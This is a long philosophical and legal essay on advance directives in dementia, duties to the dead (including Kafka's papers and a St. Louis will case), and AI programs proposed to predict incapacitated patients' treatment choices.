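Seana Shiffrin sets a lower bar, arguing that controlling one's own experience by making choices is an important part of autonomy and deserves protection in anyone who can still do it. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends some right to present autonomy because it gives people a sense of liberty. Defenders of Dworkin reply that choosing by one's values has a different order of importance from exercising one's will. They may be right, but Shiffrin's argument still matters in practice when a patient resists being washed or pushes away a needle. It applies less to hiding antibiotics in Margo's yogurt, because she has no wish about antibiotics to respect. The case for giving them to her has to rest on her welfare.

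### Desires a person no longer has

Vogelstein thinks that autonomy gives doctors no reason to follow directives like Margo's. In the case he discusses, Jane fiercely valued her intellect and independence, and she refused in advance all life-saving treatment if she became severely demented. Now she enjoys games and television and no longer seems to have any concept of dignity. She has an infection that antibiotics would easily cure. Vogelstein argues that respecting people's autonomy means honoring the desires they have, including ones they aren't currently thinking about. He concludes that because Jane no longer has the desire to avoid dementia, her autonomy doesn't favor either treating her or withholding treatment, and the decision should depend on her welfare.

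Vogelstein's main evidence is a story about Jim, who orders a blue car on Monday because blue stands for everything good and holy to him. On Tuesday a rare illness destroys his color vision and every color concept he has. That night the dealer calls his wife to ask whether Jim still wants the special paint. Vogelstein thinks she obviously wouldn't violate Jim's autonomy by saying no, and he sees no relevant difference between Jim and Jane.

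The two cases do seem to differ. People usually want a blue car assuming they will still care about blue, so when Jim stops caring, the condition for his desire no longer holds. Jane, however, wrote her directive for the time when she would have stopped caring. Vogelstein considers a version in which Jim foresees the illness and asks for blue anyway. He replies that what a desire is about can't determine whether it still counts after it has gone, and that we are biased here because we want others to follow our own directives. But whether a person meant a desire to be followed even after losing it is surely relevant to whether there is anything left to honor. Jim's story therefore shows only that some lost desires have no authority, which isn't enough to support Vogelstein's argument.

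Vogelstein has a better answer to Dworkin's example of the deranged Jehovah's Witness. A man keeps his religion while he sleeps, and the Witness likewise keeps his objection to blood while he is deranged, although it temporarily has no effect on him. Doctors who withhold the blood are following a desire he still has, so the case doesn't show that a lost desire can bind anyone. Vogelstein adds that only a small proportion of patients without capacity have truly lost the desires behind their directives. His argument doesn't undermine the directives of unconscious or delirious patients, or those of many people with moderate dementia.

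### Authenticity as the only standard

Carter proposes asking only what the patient authentically prefers, instead of weighing autonomy against welfare. She adapts John Christman's account, on which a preference is authentic if the person wouldn't feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo can't reflect, so her decision-maker has to do it for her, inferring her settled disposition from her behavior, mood and remarks. Since Margo is content day after day, Carter concludes that Margo would disown the directive and not her present enjoyment.

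This method keeps the parts of the document whose reasons still apply. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation both because she didn't want to live with dementia and because she didn't want her ribs broken for a slim chance of survival. Carter would set aside the first reason and keep the second, because nothing suggests that Margo now minds pain less. Likewise, someone who refused a treatment because it could cause incontinence should still avoid it, unless she has since had accidents that didn't seem to bother her. So people should write down their reasons, or their decision-makers won't know which parts still apply.

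Carter asks the decision-maker to imagine the present Margo with an added ability to reflect, not Margo as she was before her illness. But a Margo who could reflect might start to care again about the shape of her life and be horrified. Carter grants that this is conceivable but dismisses it because the real Margo will always have dementia. The real Margo will never regain the ability to reflect either, so Carter needs a reason to imagine her recovering that ability but not her concern for the shape of her life. Without one, her single standard comes close to siding with the present patient. Her advice about reasons is useful whether or not this objection succeeds.

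### A change of mind, a lost value and a passing reaction

People on both sides talk about what the patient "now wants", which can describe quite different situations:

| What has happened | Example | Effect on the earlier instruction |
|---|---|---|
| She has changed her mind | The Witness, in his right mind, asks for blood | Cancels it |
| She can no longer hold the old value | Jane has no concept of dignity left | Dworkin says none; his critics say it loses much or all of its authority |
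| She is having a passing reaction | The Witness begs for blood while deranged | None |

Almost everyone agrees about the top and bottom rows, so a family should first find out whether their case is in one of them. It helps to watch the person over time. Vogelstein suggests that a value has probably gone if the person consistently fails to understand, remember or affirm it. If Ruth pushes her soup away once, she may just dislike the soup. But if she seems content for six months and looks blank when her niece reads her the directive, she has probably lost the view she wrote down.

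A real change of mind is harder to recognize in someone with mild dementia. Dworkin would respect such a person's choices if they were reasonably stable and in keeping with her earlier character, and he suggests that a radical break with her old values may show she has lost the capacity for autonomy. But healthy people sometimes break with their old values too, by leaving a church or a marriage, and we don't usually take that as proof of incapacity. If a woman with early dementia discovered that the life she had dreaded was bearable, Dworkin's test might make it hard for her to persuade anyone that her change of mind was real.

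### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dworkin also asked what should happen if Margo had requested in her document that someone kill her. Dutch courts have had to answer a similar question, since euthanasia is lawful in the Netherlands under strict conditions. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. After her diagnosis, she had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than a life in a home for people with dementia. In a later version, she wrote that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said that she wanted to die and at other times that it was too soon.

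The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. When the woman moved to get up during the procedure, her family held her while the doctor finished. Prosecutors argued that the doctor should have checked whether she still wanted to die. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand in April 2020. It held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient whose dementia has left her unable to express her will, if the request covers that situation. The doctor must also meet the law's other conditions, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may interpret the request according to what the patient meant, and needn't seek confirmation from someone who can't give it. The patient's behavior still matters, because it may show that she isn't in the condition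 she had in mind when she wrote the request.

A euthanasia review committee had earlier criticized the doctor, finding the written request unclear and the use of force unacceptable. More than 200 Dutch doctors also signed a newspaper advertisement objecting to lethal injections for patients with dementia who can't confirm that they want to die.

The wording of her request is the best ground for criticism. She asked to die when she thought the time was right, which left the judgment to her, and by 2016 she could no longer make it. The court's approach lets a doctor conclude that she would have wanted help anyway. That may be true, but it is closer to substituted judgment than to following an instruction. Her movement during the procedure is poor evidence either way, since people also pull away from injections they have agreed to. The hidden sedative is more troubling, because it removed a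 chance to see how she would respond. The doctor has a stronger defense than someone following Margo's request would, because the doctor judged that this woman was suffering unbearably. Her present welfare could therefore be a reason to follow her request, while Margo's is a reason to ignore hers.

### The options in the United States

American laws on medical aid in dying don't allow anything similar. New York and Illinois recently joined 12 other jurisdictions where doctors may prescribe lethal drugs to patients who have capacity and a prognosis of six months or less. In *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia*, Pope, Wechkin and colleagues (2026) explain that these requirements exclude people with dementia because they lose capacity before they are within six months of death.

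One alternative is to stop eating and drinking while still competent, which is legal in every state and requires no particular prognosis. Some hospices now admit patients who have started. One reported on 20 such patients, all of whom completed the process and died within 4 to 23 days, according to Pope and colleagues. Stopping while competent avoids any conflict with a later self, but the person may give up months or years that she would have enjoyed. The philosopher Menzel notes that some people consider this a small sacrifice for certainty and others consider it too great.

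People who would rather wait can try to leave instructions about food. American patients can refuse a feeding tube in advance, but The Hastings Center's *Exploring a Legal and Ethical Gray Area for People with Dementia* calls it questionable whether they can also refuse food by mouth for a time when they can still swallow. Menzel and Colette Chandler-Cramer argue that such directives are probably legal already, because they follow from existing rights. *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy* (Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat, 2021) calls withholding food from these patients ethically problematic.

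The available forms differ on the question that divides Dworkin and his critics. A New York directive described by KFF Health News applies in moderate or severe dementia and lets people choose between refusing all assisted feeding and allowing feeding for comfort. The same report quotes the view that patients' present wishes should decide, so anyone who starts taking food should get it. In a document that a Seattle lawyer helped draft, the signer agrees to this in advance, stating that if she later takes the food and drink caregivers offer, they should assume she wants it (Michigan Public, 2017).

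The Seattle wording removes the conflict because the patient has already told everyone to follow what she wants later. But it may defeat the purpose of signing. A patient with advanced dementia may open her mouth when a spoon touches her lips without wanting anything, and careful hand-feeding can prolong her life for years. Medical Futility Blog's *Minimal Comfort Feeding for Patients with Advanced Dementia* (2025) presents a compromise in which caregivers give only as much food and drink as the patient needs to be comfortable, without coaxing her to eat more. This is meant to prevent both the discomfort that stopping completely could cause and the extra years that the patient had wanted to avoid. Key (2025) notes in *Palliative Care* that the approach is for people who left clear directives limiting life-prolonging care. If Ruth wants any of this, refusing a feeding tube won't be enough.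 She also needs to say what her niece should do if Ruth still seems to enjoy her food.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients write directives against their own future wishes and can later judge the results. A man with bipolar disorder may know that during mania he feels wonderful, spends his savings and refuses to see a doctor. While well, he writes that his doctors should take him to the hospital the next time he becomes manic, whatever he says then. People often call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Dutch law provides for such directives.

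Both Dworkin and Vogelstein can support the man's directive if mania takes away his capacity. Dworkin would say that the manic man can't withdraw his decision, and Vogelstein would say that he still has his ordinary desires underneath. The directive is harder to justify if it asks doctors to step in early, when he is excitable but still has capacity, because he would then resemble the Witness who begs for blood in his right mind. Carter's example raises the same problem. A man who plans to stop drinking gives his partner the key to the wine cooler. If he asks for it back during a craving, she should probably refuse. But if he has truly turned against the plan, it is no longer his settled wish, and she may struggle to tell which is the case while he is shouting for the key.

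The man with bipolar disorder will usually recover, and his doctors can then ask whether they did the right thing. If he says yes and renews the directive, they have good evidence for next time. If he says no, he can revoke it. His answer is imperfect evidence, because he can't know how the episode would have gone without the hospital, and he may want to stay on good terms with people who could commit him again. But over several episodes he can correct a directive that was based on a wrong guess.

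Nobody recovers from Margo's condition, so nobody can say afterward whether the doctors should have listened to her. The nearest substitute is to ask earlier and more often. If Ruth is diagnosed with dementia while she still has capacity, her niece could ask her every few months whether her life now is as bad as she expected, and write down the answers. If Ruth finds each stage more bearable than she had feared, her family has a reason to doubt what she wrote about the next one. If she says each time that she still wants the directive followed, even if she later seems happy, they will at least know that she had considered that she might become like Margo.

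## Whether the wishes of the dead still count

Margo was still enjoying her life, so her doctors had to consider her welfare as well as her directive. Once Ruth is dead, her family won't have her welfare to consider, and she will never find out if her niece sells the house. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* quotes the philosopher George Pitcher: "The dead, if they exist at all, are so much dust." Anyone who thinks the niece would be wronging Ruth has to explain whom she wrongs, and when. Philosophers usually assume there is no afterlife when they discuss this, because if Ruth could watch the sale from heaven, it might simply upset her.

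### Harm that nobody feels

The usual argument that people can be harmed after death starts with a case about a living person. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, though he never learns of it or suffers for it. Many people think this is still bad for him. If they are right, an event can harm someone without affecting anything he experiences, so the fact that the dead experience nothing doesn't show that they can't be harmed.

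But Nagel's man exists while his friends laugh at him, and Ruth won't exist when her niece sells the house. Joel Feinberg first answered that the harm is to a person's interests themselves, some of which continue after the person dies. According to Heathwood's *Posthumous Harm* (2026), he later withdrew the idea because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

Feinberg then argued, as Pitcher had, that the victim is the person who was once alive. Ruth, in her hospital bed, has an interest in what happens to the house in 2050. If someone sells it that year, the sale defeats the interest she had in the hospital. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) describes Pitcher's example of Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Pitcher imagined that William had been born with a condition that made an early death certain. Berkeley would then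 have had the misfortune of having a son who was certain to die young, even if Berkeley had died first and never known.

Heathwood thinks the sale doesn't change the past, though it may sound as if it does. In his example, Mia announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes another in five years, she makes it true that today's wasn't her last, but she doesn't cause anything to happen today. In the same way, a sale in 2050 would make it true that Ruth had wanted something she was never going to get.

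### Objections to posthumous harm

Ernest Partridge objected that an interest has to matter to someone, and that after Ruth's death the house no longer matters to her. He agreed that slandering the dead is wrong but denied that it harms them. To be consistent, he also had to deny that slander harms a living man whom it never affects. Many people will find that hard to accept, but anyone who accepts it loses the main reason to believe that the dead can be harmed.

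Joan Callahan objected that if a sale in 2050 harms Ruth in her hospital bed, the seller would seem to be to blame decades before doing anything. Raymond Belliotti replied that blame can begin with the act even if the harm comes earlier, which seems enough to answer her.

James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can make new descriptions of a dead person true. But he argues that harm has to make someone's life go worse, and nothing the niece does can worsen a day Ruth has already lived. Taylor is a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain affect well-being. According to a review of *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he separates harm *to* a person, which worsens her experiences, from harm *for* her, which thwarts her interests. Selling the house would harm Ruth only in the second sense. The reviewer wonders whether this difference is real,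 but it matters to Taylor in practice because if taking a dead man's organs against his wishes doesn't harm him, the lives those organs could save should count for more.

Hauskeller has a different worry. He imagines a philosopher whose masterpiece burns after his death, so his life turns out to have gone badly. Two centuries later, someone finds a secret copy and he becomes famous, so his life turns out to have gone well, until people forget him again. A defender of Pitcher can reply that the value of the life never changed, and later generations were only learning how it had gone. That reply is consistent, but it means nobody at Ruth's funeral could know how good her life had been.

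### Boonin's defense

David Boonin's 2019 book *Dead Wrong* defends posthumous harm at length. It opens with the painter Clyfford Still, who worked for most of his life to keep his art together in a single museum or, failing that, out of public view forever. He got his wish about 30 years after he died. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that splitting up the collection would have harmed him. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, sets out the main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

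1. An act can harm someone who never feels its effects.
2. If so, frustrating a person's desires can harm that person.
3. People have desires about what happens after they die, and an act after their death can frustrate those desires.
4. So an act can harm someone who is already dead.

Boonin supports the first step with a couple, Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be faithful. Carol cheats, and Bob never finds out or feels any effect. Boonin thinks she still harms him. After considering other explanations, such as that she gives him false beliefs, he concludes that she harms Bob by frustrating his desire for a faithful partner. Boonin also uses the case to answer the objection that no act can affect the past. He argues that Carol harms Bob at the moment she cheats, however far away he is, though no physical cause can cross a large distance instantly. If physical limits on distance don't apply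 to this kind of harm, physical limits on time needn't apply to it either.

Timmerman accepts the comparison but suspects it counts against the idea that frustrated desires harm people at all. He also thinks the book will mostly persuade readers who already share Boonin's intuitions about cases like Bob's. That seems right, since a hedonist will reject the first step. Philosophers disagree about which theory of well-being is true, so Ruth's family would be unwise to base their decision about the house entirely on one.

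### Which desires count

Even people who agree with Boonin don't have to count every desire. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is cured without Parfit finding out. Parfit thought it implausible that the cure would make his own life go better, so he suggested counting only desires about one's own life.

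Ruth's wishes about her funeral would pass this test. Her wish about the house probably passes while her brother still lives there, but that is less clear in 2090, when the owner may never have heard of her. Her wish to protect rivers looks more like Parfit's wish for the stranger. It would be odd if her most generous wish counted least, and Heathwood mentions an alternative that avoids this by counting a person's aims. Protecting rivers would be one of Ruth's aims because she wrote a will to help them, whereas Parfit only hopes for the stranger's cure.

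A second problem comes from Richard Brandt. His six-year-old son wanted to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wanted the ride at fifty, nobody planning for his welfare would give the old wish any weight. The dead no longer want anything either, so perhaps their old desires should count for nothing too.

One reply is that most desires, like Jim's for a blue car, count only while the person still has them, while no one wants to be cremated only if they still want it at the time. But Heathwood imagines that the boy, if asked, would have insisted on taking the ride at fifty even if he no longer wanted it by then. Even then, leaving the man at home doesn't seem to harm him.

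A more promising approach is to distinguish people who change their minds from people who die without changing them. The man of fifty has replaced the boy's judgment with his own, whereas if Ruth dies still wanting her family to keep the house, she has never withdrawn the wish. Heathwood objects that we would still ignore the boy's desire if he had lost it through a blow to the head, without ever reconsidering it. But that may be because the wish was childish. If a woman had arranged to be buried beside her husband, and a head injury later left her indifferent, most families would still bury her there. An adult's serious wish can apparently keep some force after she has lost it, at least if following it doesn't harm her now.

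Someone could also grant that the sale harms the earlier Ruth but say that the harm no longer matters because it is in the past. In another of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in the hospital with no memory of what has happened. He either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. He would rather have had the ten hours, even though that means far more pain. But this preference may make sense only for the patient. A daughter who learned that her mother had suffered for ten hours rather than one would have reason to be sorry.

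### Reasons that don't depend on harm

If Ruth's niece promises to keep the house, she has a reason to keep it whether or not selling it would harm Ruth. Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead*, doubts even this. In his example, Mrs. White gave much of her working life to a small laundromat, and her son Jimmy wonders whether he may sell it after her death. Ott argues that Jimmy can't owe his mother anything because she no longer exists. Hauskeller agrees that we can't harm the dead but thinks we can still wrong them, because wronging people, like remembering or slandering them, doesn't require affecting them.

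A plainer reply is that Ruth was alive when her niece made the promise and may have relied on it. If the niece had refused, Ruth could have left the house to someone else. The niece would be taking advantage of Ruth's trust by breaking the promise, even if nobody else ever knew she had made it.

Lam (2017), in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, says that a promise to a dying person, like any other promise, has some moral weight but can be outweighed. If he promised his child candy but could get it only by seriously wronging its owner, he wouldn't have to keep his word. Similarly, he thinks the living needn't keep a deathbed promise if doing so would require a serious sacrifice.

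The living also benefit from knowing that others will follow their wills. *Restricting Testamentary Freedom* (2013) argues that if people expected courts to ignore their wishes, they might be less happy, save less and change what they give during their lives. Partridge thought that people who respect the wishes of the dead help to maintain a practice they will one day rely on. This is a good reason to enforce wills, which are public and common, but a weak reason to keep a promise that only the niece heard, since breaking it quietly wouldn't reduce anyone's confidence in the practice. Lam would let the living decide what is best for them, and he sees vanity and narcissism in wanting our wishes to govern people after we die. That criticism may be fair to someone who wants a statue of himself, but not to Ruth if she wants her brother to keep his home.

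Survivors have claims too. Once Ruth's will takes effect, the river charity is entitled to its gift, and her brother may have nowhere else to live. These claims would remain even if Ruth's wishes no longer counted. But the niece's claim is a reason to sell, since she would have to pay for a new roof.

### Kafka's papers

After Franz Kafka died in June 1924, his friend Max Brod found two undated notes in Kafka's desk asking him to burn the papers Kafka had left, according to Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal*. Brod burned nothing and published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika* within three years. In 1935 he published the collected works, then put most of the remaining papers away in suitcases, according to the London Review of Books' *Who Owns Kafka*.

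The notes may be weaker evidence of what Kafka wanted than they seem. *Kafka asked Max Brod to burn everything. Max Brod did not* reports that Kafka had already made the same request in person at least twice, and that Brod had refused each time. Kafka left him the papers anyway. Hess (2024), in *Franz Kafka's Ambivalent Notes*, describes Brod as the one person Kafka knew would not burn them. Perhaps Kafka wanted to disown his work without destroying it. He may also have hoped that Brod would give in once he saw the request in writing, or he may have trusted nobody else.

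Kafka's behavior doesn't settle whether he wanted these papers destroyed. He burned most of what he wrote during his life, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Franz Kafka*, so he was capable of wanting his work destroyed. He was also capable of destroying it himself, and he had spared these papers. But he died in a sanatorium near Vienna, far from his desk, so he may not have had the chance to burn them. The story of the refusals also suits Brod, because it makes him look much less like a traitor.

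Brod never promised to burn the papers, so he broke no promise. His refusals also gave Kafka a chance to choose someone else, which a false promise would have taken away. On Boonin's view, though, Brod may still have harmed Kafka by publishing the papers, if Kafka really wanted them burned. The pleasure they have given readers may outweigh that harm, but it doesn't show that there was none. And if writers came to expect their wishes to be ignored, some would burn their own papers while they could.

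Brod was right not to burn Kafka's papers at once. He had reason to doubt that Kafka wanted them burned, and he could have burned them later. Publishing them needs a further justification, because he could have kept them all private, as he long did with some. Publishing the novels is easier to justify than publishing the diaries and letters, which Kafka had more obvious reasons to keep private.

### A house in St. Louis

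Louise Woodruff Johnston died in 1973. Her will told her executor to demolish her house at 4 Kingsbury Place, St. Louis, sell the land and add the proceeds to the rest of her estate. Neighbors sued, and the Missouri Court of Appeals stopped the demolition in a 2–1 decision, *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975).

The house and land were worth $40,000. The empty lot would have sold for at most $5,000, and demolition would have cost $4,350, leaving $650. The judges also accepted an estimate that adjoining properties would lose $10,000 in value. They found that nobody would benefit, not even Johnston, and called her order to demolish the house a whim. They reasoned that losing the house usually deters a living owner from knocking it down, but a testator loses nothing, so only the courts can restrain her.

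The majority cited earlier courts that had overridden the wishes of the dead. In 1882 an English judge refused to let trustees brick up a house for twenty years. In 1915 Scottish judges struck down a woman's plan for eleven statues of her family inside a tower that the public could not enter.

Judge Clemens, who dissented, complained that his colleagues were claiming "psychic knowledge" of Johnston's reasons. He was right that the record contained no evidence of them, and she may have had a reason that mattered a great deal to her. But a court can believe that a wish was sincere and still refuse to carry it out because of its effect on others.

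Clemens also doubted that the demolition would do much damage. The street already had one vacant lot, which the trustees kept in good order. The city made the street a landmark only after Johnston died, when residents sensed that demolition was coming and applied for the status. The people who stood to inherit the lost $39,350 had never objected. The case for stopping her therefore rests mainly on the loss to her neighbors, for which the judges had only an estimate.

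A court can treat an instruction differently when the reason for it is known. In a later New York case, reproduced by FindLaw, the court distinguished Anna Beck's will from Johnston's because Beck's instruction had an explanation: she had negotiated agreements with the city about demolishing her house and had relied on them.

### Legal limits on control by the dead

Smolensky observes that judges consistently speak of the dead as having rights. But the Missouri judges quoted an older ruling that the power to leave property by will comes from the state, which can attach conditions to it.

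The law can put a family's claims ahead of a will. In most American states, a widow or widower can claim a share of the estate regardless of the will. France and many other countries reserve a fixed part for children. In England, which sets no fixed shares, a court can order reasonable provision for a spouse, a child or someone the dead person was supporting. Ruth's brother couldn't claim merely as her brother, but he might if she had been supporting him by letting him live in her house.

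The rule against perpetuities limits how long a testator can leave the ownership of property unsettled. Traditionally, a gift fails unless anyone who becomes entitled to it is certain to do so within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the will took effect. If Ruth left the house to the first of her niece's descendants to become a doctor, the gift would fail because that might not happen for two centuries. England now uses a fixed period of 125 years for new wills, and some American states let trusts last for centuries or forever. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019), also by Lam, criticizes the return of permanent control by the wealthy dead, and Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithm Dead Hands*, agrees that modern reforms have weakened the law's old hostility to it.

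Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so their purposes sometimes become impossible or pointless. Courts can then redirect the money to a similar purpose, under a doctrine called cy près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". If Ruth set up a fund to clean a river polluted by a tannery, and the tannery later closed and the river recovered, a court could let the trustees spend the money on another river. This resembles substituted judgment, since the court follows her broader intent when it can no longer carry out her exact instructions.

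Johnston lost on grounds of public policy, which bars wishes that do too much damage to other people. A related rule applies to Ruth's house. According to *A Will for Willa Cather*, the law strongly disfavors unreasonable restrictions on an owner's freedom to sell. If Ruth's will gave her niece the house on condition that no one ever sold it, a court would normally strike out the condition and let the niece keep the house. In a 1926 Connecticut case, which the Missouri judges also cited, a testator had forbidden tall buildings and leases of more than a year on land in the middle of Waterbury. The court rejected the restrictions, which could have lasted 75 years or more, because they hurt both the beneficiaries and the city's growth.

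### What Ruth's family owes her

Ruth's request has no legal force because it isn't in her will, and adding it wouldn't give her what she asked for. Her family still has some moral reason to keep the house, because she cares about it and may die without changing her mind. That reason is strongest while her brother lives there and weakens as the people she knew die. It is never strong enough to require her niece to go bankrupt.

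If Ruth mainly wants to protect her brother, she can change her will while she still has the capacity, leaving the house in a trust that lets him live there for the rest of his life and then passes it to her niece, who could sell it. If Ruth wants the family to keep the house forever, her niece shouldn't promise that just to comfort her. The niece could promise to keep it for as long as Ruth's brother needs it and she can afford the repairs, and tell Ruth plainly that she won't promise more. Ruth may be disappointed, but she will still have time to leave the house to someone else.

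## AI systems that predict an incapacitated patient's choices

Suppose Ruth is unconscious with pneumonia, and her directive doesn't mention antibiotics. Her niece has to predict what Ruth would choose, and relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time. Researchers have proposed two kinds of program to help. One would predict Ruth's choice from what similar people say they want, and the other would use Ruth's own writings and records. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, nobody had adopted such a program in clinical practice 18 years after the first proposal.

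### Predicting from similar people

A Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, would start with a large survey. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, propose putting 110 to 130 questions to a representative sample of adults. About 80 concern the respondent, including her age, religion, health and experience of hospitals. A few concern general goals, such as whether she would rather stay alert even if that means more pain.

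The remaining questions concern 10 to 20 imagined situations in which she couldn't decide for herself. For example, a burdensome treatment might offer a good chance of returning to good health, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition and a slight chance of death. Without treatment she would receive palliative care and die. She says whether she would want the treatment, and how strongly. Rid and Wendler include how the patient would fare after treatment because it strongly affects what people choose. Some older questionnaires left this out and named only a treatment and a condition, such as gallbladder surgery for someone with Alzheimer's disease.

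Statisticians would then work out how people's characteristics relate to their choices. When a patient lost capacity, her doctor would enter her details and situation into the program. Rid and Wendler's example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The program would estimate how likely she was to want treatment, and her doctor and surrogate would discuss the estimate. They would use it only if they knew neither what she wanted nor which treatment was best for her.

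Predicting the most common answer works about as well as asking surrogates, so Rid and Wendler expect a program that also considers personal characteristics to do better. They cite research from many fields in which statistical formulas beat expert judgment in 60 percent of comparisons and matched it in the rest.

They also hope to relieve surrogates, at least a third of whom find these decisions a serious emotional burden. One surrogate who had no regrets explained, "I was carrying out her wishes." But if Ruth is estimated to be 70 percent likely to want antibiotics, there is also a 30 percent chance that she doesn't, and Rid and Wendler accept that this could make some relatives feel worse.

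### Predicting from the patient's own records

A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would use material from Ruth herself. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose adapting a language model to one person. In outline, the people building and using it would:

1. Collect material about her. This could include emails, medical records, social media posts, her answers to questions about imaginary illnesses and, after she loses capacity, her relatives' answers about her.
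2. Fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on this material so that its output reflects her views and style. They could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by repeating the training on them more times.
3. Describe her illness and the treatment options to the model, and ask what she would want.
4. Obtain a predicted choice, along with estimates of how certain she would be and how involved she would want her family to be.
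5. Weigh the prediction alongside what her relatives and doctors know.

Developers could also skip the fine-tuning and put a person's answers directly into the prompt. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes such a prototype. Fifteen people taught an AI proxy their preferences by working through scenarios, such as learning that they had incurable cancer and one to two years to live. They decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the proxy's recommendation and its reasons. The study explored how people used the proxy and didn't test its accuracy.

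When Earp and colleagues made their proposal, the evidence for it was indirect. One group had fine-tuned a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, and the model's answers to new questions were convincingly similar to his. Other models had predicted people's film ratings. Earp and colleagues admit that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death.

### What the tests found

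*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working prototype. Researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from information hospitals are likely to have on file, and one from more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. The best model was 70.6 percent accurate on people whose answers it hadn't trained on. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out that two critics of the P4, Starke and Jox, were among the prototype's developers.

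Comparing the models with the participants' own partners is fairer than comparing them with averages from other studies. But the result covers only one decision. It is also less impressive if most participants made the same choice about resuscitation, because a model could then do well by always predicting that choice.

Some of the participants' answers may also have been based on mistakes. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which used the same Swiss survey, found that people who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A program trained on their answers might accurately predict choices they would abandon if they knew the odds. Rid and Wendler wanted to inform people before surveying them, so that their answers would be closer to considered preferences.

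*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, now an old language model, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between two treatments 48 times, trading off survival, health limitations and cost, and GPT-4 then had to predict 20 new choices. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues put the accuracy of this kind of prediction at about 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. But they describe this as predicting the average patient's choices when patients have similar preferences, and say it remains unclear whether models can predict the choices of individuals who differ. Ruth's niece would most need help predicting Ruth's choices if Ruth wanted something unusual.

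In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues studied whether models could take a patient's values into account in 50 simulated cases. Such cases can show whether a recommendation fits the values in a patient's file, but not whether a real patient would have chosen it.

Supporters of the P4 often cite a study of 1,052 people by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. The researchers gave language models transcripts of interviews with these people and asked the models to answer a general social survey as each person would. The models matched the participants' answers about 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated their own answers 80 percent of the time, for example, the models would have been right about 68 percent of the time. People on both sides of the debate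 have mistakenly treated the 85 percent as the share of answers the models got right. The survey asked about subjects such as government spending and God, but not about ventilators.

### Asking about values or about dilemmas

Earp and colleagues suggest that people could also prepare information for a program while they are well, by answering general questions about how much certain values matter to them or by saying what they would decide in concrete scenarios.

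Answers about abstract values could leave out much of what a program or a surrogate needs to know. Two people might both rate independence as very important, but one would endure a month on a ventilator for a small chance of regaining it and the other wouldn't. Their decisions about the ventilator show how each weighs independence against suffering, and their comments may explain why. A few decisions with reasons may guide Ruth's niece better than a page of ratings.

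Researchers could test this by giving a program either a person's ratings or her decisions, and comparing how well it predicts her other answers. But her decisions about dilemmas might help more just because they resemble the questions the program has to answer, even if her ratings were an equally good guide to what she cares about.

Even a very accurate program would improve few decisions if relatives had the final say and ignored it. Rid and Wendler want a pilot study, ideally including a randomized trial, to measure how different ways of using a P3 affect surrogates and doctors.

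### Whether a P4 could tell a family anything new

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 would fail even if it sometimes predicted correctly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Either Ruth's records contain evidence that shows what she would want, or they don't.
2. If they do, her family should look at that evidence directly, since fine-tuning strips away its context. The P4 is unnecessary.
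3. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. The P4 is unhelpful, and it is misleading if her family thinks that the answer came from her records.

In Marchegiani's example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious with brain damage, and if she survives she will be completely paralyzed. A month earlier, she told a close friend that she couldn't think of anything worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family would learn more from what she told her friend, because they could see that it was recent and came from a long, thoughtful conversation with someone she trusted.

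In another version, Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people. She recently told a friend she had doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a P4 to reproduce the view that appears most often, which may no longer be Alice's.

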